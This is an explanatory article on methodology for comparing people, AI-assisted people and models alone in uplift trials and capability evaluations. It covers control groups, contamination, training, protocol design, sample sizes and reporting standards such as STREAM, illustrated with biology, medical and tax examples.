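After scoring, the researcher still has to choose which scores to compare. Suppose five accountants score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a tax test, and three models score 45, 55 and 75.

| | Average model (58) | Best model (75) |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accountant (60)** | Accountant leads by 2 | Model leads by 15 |
| **Best accountant (80)** | Accountant leads by 22 | Accountant leads by 5 |

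From the same eight scores, a company could report that its model beats accountants by 15 points, and an accountants' association could report that its members beat AI by 22. Comparing averages with averages, or best with best, avoids the most obvious unfairness.

Luck inflates a study's single best score even more than the average of its top half, especially in a large group. If ten people are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points above the average. Comparing the best of 50 people with the best of three models therefore favours people. The remedy is to choose the best performer on one set of questions and report their score on another.

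Hackenburg and colleagues compared the best individual persuaders with the average AI, which favours the people. They made 318 estimates, one for each person in each study, and adjusted them for luck by pulling extreme results towards the group average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those studies. Without the adjustment, three people were above the AI by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone could have produced about 16 such results. The AI's lead in unrestricted text conversations therefore doesn't depend on averaging strong human persuaders with weak ones.

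The paper's last experiment instead compared the best AI model with average professionals. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either one of 18 professional canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier studies. The AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence, and the paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective rests on this comparison. Choosing the model from earlier results was sound, because a charity would also choose the best one available. The researchers could have selected people the same way by bringing back only the canvassers who had done best in the previous study.

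## Setting up the control group and preparing people to use the model

Measured uplift depends on the control group as much as on the model. If a search engine starts answering questions with AI, the control group's score rises and the uplift falls, even though the chatbot is as useful as before. The assisted group's score depends on how well people use the chatbot, which varies between people and changes with practice. In interviews held in July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues found that researchers struggle with both problems. Most interviewees were at American universities and research institutes, and only one worked for an AI company.

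### What the control group stands for

A control group can have no help, the internet without AI, or whatever people use today. In the tax study, the assisted group had the internet and the chatbot and averaged 13 points out of 20. With invented scores for three possible control groups, the results might be:

| What the control group has | Control score | Uplift | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|
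| Only the folder of documents | 5 | 8 | The internet and the chatbot together |
| The internet, with all AI blocked | 9 | 4 | The chatbot, compared with a world without AI |
| Usual tools, including AI search summaries and an older free chatbot | 12 | 1 | The new chatbot, compared with what people already have |

As Google's study of clinicians showed, a control group with no help is rarely useful, because the measured uplift then includes gains people could have made by searching.

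The choice between the other two depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do needs a control group without AI. A company deciding whether to release one more model may care more about what that model adds to those already available. What counts as "without AI" also changes over time. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an assistant that writes code, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over autocomplete.

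Giving the control group today's tools has two drawbacks. It makes the effect smaller, so the study needs more participants to detect it. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an uplift of 1 point takes 16 times as many people as detecting an uplift of 4 points. Using today's tools as the control can also hide gradual change. If five successive releases each add 1 point, each study will show only a small uplift, even though the releases have added 5 points in total. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Developers can guard against it by also running a control group without AI, which requires 50% more participants if the three groups are the same size.

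Companies that release a product in stages could cheaply get a control group with realistic tools, because people who don't have the product yet carry on as usual. Researchers can then compare them with people who do have it. Another interviewee thought this opportunity was underused. The comparison is fair only if the order of release is unrelated to skill, so starting with the keenest customers would bias the comparison.

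### How AI reaches the control group

Paskov and colleagues distinguish *contamination*, when control participants use a forbidden tool themselves, from *spillover*, when the tool influences them through other people. Control participants in an uplift study may have a chatbot on their phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses a chatbot and benefits as much as the assisted group, then

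measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

If the true uplift is 4 points and a quarter of the control group cheats, the study measures an uplift of 3 points. It would need about 1.8 times as many participants, or (4/3)², to detect the effect as reliably. A researcher who knows the cheating rate *c* can correct the estimate by dividing 3 by 0.75. But if only 10% of the control group admits to cheating, she will divide by 0.9 and get 3.3, which is still too low.

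| How AI gets in | Remedies | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in search results | Blocking them on the device and the network | Web pages written by chatbots, and AI features that appear during the study |
| Private use of chatbots | Study laptops, logs, and a chance to confess afterwards | Use at home, and people who won't confess |
| Talk between participants | Separate rooms, staggered sessions, and recruits who don't know each other | Conversations outside the study |

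The eight-week biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used most of these remedies. The researchers blocked AI tools, including search summaries, kept the two groups in separate spaces, and told participants not to study for the tasks at home. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for help, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Even if all four had gained the full benefit of AI, they would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%. The survey could have missed others, though, because participants spent most of each day away from the laboratory.

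Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested offering an amnesty, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay, and then excluding those participants' data. Exclusions can make the groups less comparable, so it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate how much the cheating affected the results.

Bonuses for success encourage participants to persist as a real user might, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. A bonus for following the rules, paid regardless of score, reduces this temptation but doesn't encourage effort. The researcher could pay both bonuses if she can supervise the sessions closely.

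When participants share an office or a classroom, it may be impossible to stop them from talking to each other. The researcher can instead assign whole offices to each group. This reduces statistical power, because colleagues tend to have similar scores. With *m* people in each office and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' scores, the researcher needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many participants as when assigning people individually. For offices of 20 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.9 times as many.

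Strictly blocking AI makes the control group less like ordinary people, many of whom now read AI summaries without looking for them. This matters if the results are supposed to describe how much people will gain from their next chatbot, but not if the control group is meant to represent a world without AI.

### The eight-week laboratory trial

The biology trial is an unusually strong test of whether models help novices do practical work rather than just answer questions. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and assessors didn't know which group had produced the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together represented a longer biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety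 classifiers switched off, and 76 to have only the internet.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the assisted group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did. The assisted group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

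The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the assisted group would succeed. Given the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Because of this floor effect, the main result provides little evidence about whether the models helped.

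Other results point towards a modest benefit:

- **Single tasks.** The assisted group had a higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, and the assisted group succeeded there about six days sooner on average. The P value for the success rates was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would give a weaker result.
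- **Partial progress.** The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the assisted group completed 21 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a group that is ahead at one step is likely to be ahead at the next.
- **All tasks together.** A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

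The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than the main outcome does. If half of novices would succeed at a task without a model, a 1.4-fold effect would mean about 70% succeed with one. The interval also includes no effect and a moderate reduction in success. It makes a threefold effect unlikely for these models and participants. But as an interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues, a study has to test one particular route to a goal, and finding little uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

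Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the control group became more convinced that models would have helped, while the assisted group became less convinced that the models were helping. This doesn't seem to have discouraged the control group, because the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them things that written advice couldn't.

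### Smaller and older studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a much smaller trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group could use only non-AI internet resources, while the other could also use OpenAI's o1 and was encouraged to use its "deep research" mode. Everyone attempted a routine three-day task and could retry it if they failed.

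| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The final difference between the groups is one person. If seven of the ten participants were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the assisted group half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly call the results consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

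The control condition also changed during the trial, because an expert offered help to participants who got stuck, sometimes with writing another prompt. The control group therefore had the internet and some expert advice, while the assisted group could get coaching in how to use the model. Both kinds of help probably raised scores, and nobody can tell which group gained more. Helping people who are stuck lets researchers observe the later stages of a task, but they should record the unaided result first.

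Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, which leaves more room for the model to help. The risk is that the tasks will be too hard for both groups, as in the eight-week trial, where hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples or missing supplies, that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. If designers choose obstacles because a model is good at solving them, the study will exaggerate the model's usefulness. Obstacles should be ones that a real user would probably meet.

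Before these trials, most public studies with human participants tested whether people could find information and write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* puts two well-known studies from January 2024, by OpenAI and RAND, in this category. Both are now mainly of historical interest because their participants could only have used models that existed by then. The assisted group in the eight-week trial had o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, all released in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken these too. A critic of OpenAI's study also argued that its correction for testing several outcomes was too strict, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

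### Skill with AI, now and later

Some people ask a chatbot one vague question and give up, while others give it all the relevant documents, check its answers and ask follow-up questions. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice.

Another interviewee complained about confusion between how well people use a model for a task now and how well they will use it a few years after its release. Even a well-run trial with today's participants measures only the first, but a decision about releasing a model often depends on the second.

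A researcher can partly bridge the gap by measuring people's skill before the study and reporting uplift separately for each level. In the tax study, it might look like this:

| Experience with chatbots | Uplift | Share of filers today | Share in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Some | 4 | 30% | 30% |
| A lot | 7 | 20% | 60% |

The average uplift is 3.1 points with today's mix of filers (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7) and 5.5 points with the future mix. The future figure assumes that people who gain experience later will do as well as those who have it now. That may be too optimistic, because early users may also be better with computers or more interested in the subject. But chatbots may also become easier to use, so that people need less skill.

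There is little evidence that skill matters this much. In the eight-week trial, the researchers checked whether uplift on the cell-culture task depended on participants' reported experience with language models. If anything, experienced participants gained less, but the estimate was uncertain enough that they may have gained slightly more. Use within the assisted group ranged from almost none to 1.4 million generated tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text), but people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful.

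Skill may still matter despite these findings, because self-reported experience is a poor measure of it and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference in uplift between subgroups. Heavy use can also reflect difficulty, since people who are stuck ask more questions. A short practical test on an unrelated subject, such as using a chatbot to plan a complicated journey, would measure skill better. Researchers could then randomise separately within each skill level, so that the assisted group doesn't get most of the skilled users by chance.

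### Models that change during a study

Companies can change a model without giving it a new name. One interviewee was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Changes to the software around a model, such as its system prompt or safety filters, can have similar effects.

If everyone in the assisted group gets a new model at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is an average over the old and new versions. In the eight-week trial, participants could use GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result therefore mostly reflects older models, although a novice who was almost finished could still have benefited from a new one.

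The comparison becomes unfair if the researcher tests most control participants before a model update and most assisted participants after it, because other things, such as the quality of search engines, may have changed too. She can avoid this by randomly assigning people to both groups on every test date. Ideally, the company would also guarantee a fixed version of the model for the length of the study. If it won't, she can ask the model the same 20 questions every week and check whether its answers or refusals change.

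Even a stable study becomes outdated quickly. One interviewee described reviewers asking for results with another model as if the researchers could simply rerun the test, when they would have had to recruit a new group of people.

### Why people with a model can score below it

How much a model helps people depends on the information they give it and how they use its answers. In the biology benchmarks and the first physician trial, assisted participants often scored below the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a randomised study of medical decisions, with 1,298 members of the public, ten medical scenarios and three models. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, participants with a model were no better than the control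 group at deciding what to do and were worse at naming the relevant conditions, though the models did well alone.

Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. An invented example shows how these problems add up. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has a full written description of a patient, but only 30% of the time when something important is missing. Participants give it a full description in 70% of cases. Its advice is then right in

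0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of cases.

If participants accept 80% of the right advice and correct 10% of the wrong advice, their final answers are right in

0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 60% of cases.

The people score 30 points below the chatbot alone. Incomplete descriptions account for 18 of those points, and the way people handled the chatbot's advice accounts for the other 12. They would have done better if they had followed the chatbot every time, even though it was often wrong.

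Researchers can make the same calculation with real conversations by scoring the model's advice in each one and comparing it with the participant's final answer. This separates poor questions from poor use of the answers. They can also give a fresh copy of the model only the facts that the participant supplied. If its advice is no better than in the original conversation, the participant probably left out necessary facts. If it is much better, the problem may have been how the participant asked.

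**Poor questions** may be the main cause among novices and patients, who may not know which details matter. In the eight-week trial, people got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get accurate help with a task that required analysing genetic sequences. This was partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which better questions might not have prevented.

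**Misplaced distrust** is harder to establish. Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice both lower people's scores, so an average score can't show which happened. The assisted group's declining confidence in the models could have been a reasonable response to their errors.

Unequal conditions, such as the researchers' refined prompt in the first physician trial, can produce a gap between the model alone and people using it, even if those people use it perfectly. To find out how much of the gap comes from how people use the model, researchers need to run the model alone with the same product, settings and information that participants had.

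### When a blindfolded team does worse

The ranking can also reverse if the model-led condition is the disadvantaged one. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science article, look for mistakes in its code and propose further checks.

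Human-only teams couldn't use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance, and the organisers asked them not to read the article or look at its data or code.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, on average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
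| Minor errors found, on average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% score includes human help, so it doesn't measure the model alone. People wrote the prompts, uploaded the files and ran some of the code, but they couldn't use their own judgement about what was in them. ChatGPT was also at a disadvantage because its built-in software ran Python, while the teams worked in Stata and R, and members of AI-led teams reported that it lost track of long conversations. Testing a modern agent with direct access to the files and the right software would be very different. Brodeur and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on what AI could do.

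The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is much fairer. It shows no uplift in reproducing results, but human-only teams already succeeded 94% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. The organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves with small adjustments.

Finding errors left more room for improvement, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the unassisted teams. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), and random assignment makes ChatGPT's availability a likely cause. People may have read the code less carefully because they could ask ChatGPT about it, but the study didn't test this. Assisted participants later said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams weren't measurably faster. The models date from 2024, so the result is better evidence about how access to a tool can distract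 people than about how well current models find errors.

Together, these studies best support an explanation that combines incomplete information and unequal conditions. There is less evidence that people generally distrust models too much. When people score below the model alone, it makes sense to equalise the conditions first. Otherwise, the researcher may train people to overcome a disadvantage that she created.

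### Whether to train participants

Training people to use the model can make a trial fairer, less realistic or both, depending on who gets the training and which users the trial is meant to represent. If only the assisted group is trained, the measured uplift includes the effect of whatever the course teaches. For instance, a course that works through an example tax return would also teach people about tax.

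In the eight-week trial, the researchers avoided this by giving all 153 participants the same four-hour course before assigning them to groups, although the paper sometimes describes the assisted condition as models plus training. The course covered writing prompts, using images and documents, and spotting false answers, but used no examples from the study's tasks. The trial therefore measures what access to models adds for people who already have basic training. In the reproducibility study, by contrast, the hour of ChatGPT training was compulsory for teams using ChatGPT and optional for human-only teams.

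Training everyone teaches the control group to use the tool it must then avoid, which could increase the temptation to cheat and the feeling of missing out. Researchers could instead train each group in its own tools for the same amount of time, as the BCG trial did. That makes the time and attention equal, but the result again includes the effect of two different courses.

A study of ordinary customers should give participants the same training customers get, which is often none. Four hours of instruction would make the assisted group unusually skilled and the measured uplift too high. But four hours may be far too little for a study of a determined person who could practise for months. The paper on the eight-week trial acknowledges that the trial may have underestimated what more proficient novices could achieve, and suggests longer and more frequent training in future.

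The same trial can cover both cases if the researcher randomly chooses which people in the assisted group get training. In the tax study, suppose the control group averages 9 points, untrained chatbot users 11 and trained users 14. If the course contains nothing about tax and would barely change the scores of people without a chatbot, access alone adds 2 points and training adds another 3. She should report the 2 points as the uplift for people who get the product today without training. The combined 5 points are a better guide to what people may achieve once they know how to use it, although months of practice could raise that figure.

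Training should end with a practice task and a check that people can perform basic operations, such as uploading a document and asking the chatbot to correct a mistake. Early volunteers at Los Alamos found a version of ChatGPT with voice and video distracting, and they repeatedly got instructions from it to press red buttons that didn't exist. The team switched to o1 before the trial. A short rehearsal with the actual product and equipment can reveal such problems in time to fix them. If someone fails the check, the researcher should offer more practice or exclude them before assigning groups.

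## Writing and reporting a matched protocol

Removing an asymmetry before a study takes less work than correcting for it afterwards, so the best time to match the groups is while writing the protocol, the document that fixes in advance how the study will run. Suppose a charity helps people choose home-energy tariffs. Its members currently use a search engine to compare tariffs, and the charity is deciding whether to pay for a chatbot for them. The chatbot's supplier also claims that its model beats professional energy advisers.

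### The protocol, step by step

1. State the decision and the comparison. The charity will pay if the chatbot raises members' scores by at least 2 points out of 20, so the main comparison is between the assisted and control groups. The supplier's claim needs a second comparison, between the model alone and advisers under equal conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for the main finding. It names the population and task, the AI access, the estimated effect, the outcome, what the control group had, the study period and the limits of the result. The researcher can write this sentence before the study and leave only the numbers blank. If she can't say what the control group had, she isn't ready to recruit one.

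2. Write one task packet for all the groups. Here it contains the instructions, a description of a household, a year of its meter readings, fifteen tariff sheets and an answer form. Anything that only one group needs, such as login details, goes on a separate cover sheet, so that anyone can see how the instructions differ. The researcher prepares four households and gives each participant one at random, because results from a single household might reflect a quirk of its bill.

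3. Fill in the six parts of the condition for each group. The table below includes the model twice, once under conditions like the participants' and once in the supplier's own set-up.

| Part | Control and assisted groups | Advisers | Model, matched run | Model, supplier's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Packet and open web | Packet and open web | Packet and open web, through a search tool | Packet, with the tariffs retyped as one tidy table |
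| Tools | Spreadsheet, calculator and paper; the chatbot for the assisted group only | Spreadsheet, calculator and paper | Code and a notes file, as in the members' chatbot | Code, notes file and a ready-made tariff calculator |
| Instructions | Packet text; cover sheet on logging in | Packet text; cover sheet on logging in | Packet text; cover sheet on returning the form | Supplier's prompt, which warns about exit fees |
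| Time | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes | No limit |
| Attempts | One | One | One per run; average of ten runs per household | Best of ten per household |
| Grading | Two blinded graders; blanks score zero | Same | Same; refusals score zero, with a separate count | Same as the matched run |

4. Justify each remaining difference. For each one, the researcher writes down which side it favours and why she is keeping it. People will see AI summaries in their search results, while the model's search tool returns plain pages. This may slightly favour people, but members' own search engines work this way, and the model can summarise pages itself. The model will probably finish in minutes, but with one attempt per run it can't turn speed into extra tries. The assisted group's chatbot and the advisers' experience are the factors under study. Nothing in the second comparison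 justifies the tariff calculator, so it stays out of the matched run.

5. Pilot the packet with one person and one model. A pilot this small can't estimate an effect, but it can reveal faults. The person may spend ten minutes looking for the answer form, or the model may misread a scanned tariff sheet. After fixing the packet, the researcher needs a new person, because the first has already seen the task. She will also need a somewhat larger pilot to check for ceiling and floor effects.

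6. Freeze the versions. The researcher numbers and dates the packet, rubric, prompts and harness, and records the exact model version. She then registers the plan publicly, with one main outcome and the rules for excluding participants. Any later change gets a new number and a written reason.

7. Randomise. She first measures participants' experience with chatbots and with energy bills, because measurements taken after people learn their group could be biased. She then assigns people at random within each level of experience, and records the software, the random seed and who ran it.

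8. Log access. Besides searches and the pages opened, the log covers people's chatbot conversations, their active and idle time, and the model's commands. A log can show that a control participant opened a chatbot on the study laptop, or that an assisted participant never did.

9. Grade blind. Both sets of model runs go in with the human answers. The 2026 guidelines suggest setting a minimum level of agreement between graders in advance, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, and checking during the study that their standards don't drift.

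10. Rerun the model under the human condition. The matched run should take place in the same weeks as the human sessions, so that people and the model search the same web.

11. Publish the matched and unmatched results side by side, with the completed table.

Recruitment and pay belong directly beneath the table, not in it, because they describe who the participants are and how hard they are likely to try. Here, members earn £20 for the session and advisers earn £60, and both can earn a bonus for a good answer.

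### How many participants

Suppose members' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. An uplift of 2 points is then 0.4 standard deviations, the top of the range (0.3 to 0.4) that the guidelines suggest for planning when there are no earlier results to go by. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the uplift to detect, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the chance of detecting the uplift. For an 80% chance, z₂ is 0.84. At the guidelines' strict significance level of 0.005, z₁ is 2.81, so n = 2 × 3.65² × 25 / 4, or about 167.

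| Significance level | Per group, to detect 2 points | Per group, to detect 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99 | 175 |
| 0.005 | 167 | 296 |

The charity chooses the strict level and an uplift of 2 points. It rounds up to 168 people per group, so that 42 people in each group work on each household. If 15% of recruits don't finish, it needs to recruit 396 people to end with 336. It also recruits 32 advisers, eight per household.

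A study of this size would probably distinguish a 2-point uplift from zero, but it might not show that the uplift exceeds 2 points. If the true uplift is 3 points, detecting the extra point takes about 670 people per group. The charity should decide beforehand whether an estimate above 2 points is enough or the whole confidence interval has to be above 2.

Readers should also check the significance level behind any claim about statistical power. According to the guidelines, for example, a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The chance is about 10% at the guidelines' own significance level of 0.005 and about a third at the usual 0.05, which is still poor.

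### Reporting both results

The finished study might produce these average scores:

| Group | Average score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Control group | 9.6 |
| Assisted group | 12.4 |
| Advisers | 15.2 |
| Model, matched run | 13.9 |
| Model, supplier's set-up | 17.4 |

The uplift is 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.9. The chatbot clearly helps members, and it probably helps them by at least the 2 points the charity requires.

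The model leads the advisers by 2.2 points in the supplier's set-up but trails them by 1.3 in the matched run, so the supplier's claim depends on its set-up. If advisers' scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the model's scores on the same household vary from run to run by 2, the 95% confidence interval for the matched gap runs from 2.8 points behind to 0.2 ahead, so the study's results don't show whether the model or the advisers would do better under equal conditions.

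The supplier's result still belongs in the report. A company with engineers, unlike the charity's members, could build its own tariff calculator and have a specialist choose the best of ten answers, so 17.4 may be the more relevant score for that company. With both results and the table, readers can use the score that fits their situation.

### What the standards require

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers reports on benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and further details needed for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

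For a human baseline, developers must at least report the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time limit and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires describing how the developer recruited and motivated participants, the uncertainty in their scores, and the time they actually spent on a typical question. Developers must disclose important differences from the model's test, for instance if experts answered only questions in their own field. All this has to appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation ran the baseline and published the details elsewhere. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another reference point.

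The 33 guidelines apply to randomised uplift trials and fall under five principles. These cover whether a test measures the intended ability, whether AI access caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check it. The table shows where the two documents address the six parts of a condition.

| Part | STREAM: people | STREAM: model | 33 guidelines: control and assisted groups |
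|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Resources available | Web search, if any | Equal access to information |
| Tools | Resources available | Tools and harness | Identical interfaces apart from the AI |
| Instructions | No separate item | Prompting methods | Shared instructions and prompts; no extra training for one group |
| Time | Limit and time spent | Limits on running time or output | Logs of active and idle time |
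| Attempts | No separate item | Methods such as best of several | Logs of revisions, but no rule on attempts |
| Grading | Same measures as for the model, where possible | Rubric, graders and effect of refusals | Same rubric; blinded graders |

STREAM has no separate item for the instructions people receive or the number of attempts they get. Both fall under its general requirement to disclose important differences, but developers can disclose only the differences they notice. The human version of the long virology task was missing a section, and a report's author could easily overlook a gap like that. Filling in a table for every group makes such gaps easier to see.

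STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting. The energy supplier could give its model ten attempts and a tariff calculator, disclose both, and still get full credit for describing its elicitation. STREAM's closest criterion to a matched run covers alternative testing conditions, such as different access to tools. A developer must report results under such conditions or say that it didn't test any. A rerun under the human condition would be a good way to meet this criterion, but STREAM doesn't require one.

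STREAM covers uplift trials only in a preliminary appendix, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how evaluators chose the task, how they defined "novice", how they limited cheating, what AI training and experience participants had, which models they used, and whether safeguards were active. Many interviewees said that assisted participants often use the model less than researchers expect. Some had instead seen participants neglect the web because they had a chatbot. Researchers can check which happened by logging both model and web use.

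Among the 33 guidelines, the most important for matching is number 25, which requires conditions to be identical except for access to AI. Number 13 requires researchers to track whether people actually use the tools they were assigned, and numbers 16 and 18 cover blinded grading and a common rubric. Two others need some care:

- Number 14 recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface, with the same layout as the assisted group's but with the AI switched off. This is sensible for isolating what the model adds, because a well-designed app can help people even without AI. But the energy charity's members would otherwise use an ordinary browser, so a placeholder would give its control group an unfamiliar tool. In a study of real use, the better interface is part of the product.
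- Number 15 recommends reporting outcomes both with and without adjustment for time. The unadjusted figure is the uplift, because any extra time the chatbot encourages is part of its effect.

The guidelines don't cover model-alone runs. They exclude evaluations based purely on benchmarks, and guideline 18 applies the same rubric to people's work with and without AI but doesn't mention answers from a model alone. No guideline specifies how to prompt a model, which tools to give it or how many attempts to allow. So neither document covers the comparison between assisted people and the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues partly fill this gap by asking developers to publish scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. But five numbers like those in the energy study would mislead readers if they were published without the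 condition that produced each one.

Both documents are recent. STREAM describes itself as a starting point, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves studies. For the expert baseline, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* provides a separate checklist covering design and execution as well as reporting.

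### What developers disclosed

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares three model reports with the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as the criteria for human and automated graders, counts as one.

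At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one benchmark, and at least one fully met 8. No report met the other 7. Individual benchmarks did worse than this combined score suggests:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any benchmark |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any benchmark |

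None of the reports gave an example question, full elicitation details, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't fill in the model's column of a condition table.

All three reports included the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. A developer could often fill such gaps by copying a few facts from the benchmark's original paper.

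Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, which made the model's scores much more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But the model and the experts took different versions of the virology test. The model had to choose one answer from a list, while the experts had the harder task of selecting every correct statement. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference below the chart.

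OpenAI's results show how much the answer format can matter. On the single-answer version of the test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better. When SecureBio, which developed the test, ran both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Experts scored about 22% on the harder version, so o3 led them by about 22 points. Comparing the experts' score with o3's 59% on the single-answer version would raise that lead to about 37 points. The extra 15 points would come from the mismatched versions, apart from any small effect of a change in the question set. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI's choice didn't depart from published advice.

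The assessment is a limited measure of current practice. All three reports came out before the STREAM standard, so they show what developers chose to disclose without it. Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They left out uplift trials and red-teaming, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time.

Developers' latest risk judgements still depend on comparisons with people. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but can't functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places that model in the same category and cites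 weaknesses that limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

Judging whether the model could help people with basic training requires evidence of uplift, so the important details are what the control group could read and use, and how long both groups had. Judging whether it could replace experts depends more on elicitation, because a poor prompt or harness can produce weaknesses that a better one would remove.

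The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 remains well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Anthropic reports that METR's external testing produced consistent findings. This adds independent evidence, but both testers could have made the same mistake if they used a similar set-up.

### Cost and secrecy

One of developers' two main objections to full disclosure is that it takes time from safety teams that already work to tight release schedules. McCaslin and colleagues reply that evaluators can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a template. Outside testers can complete the parts they know best.

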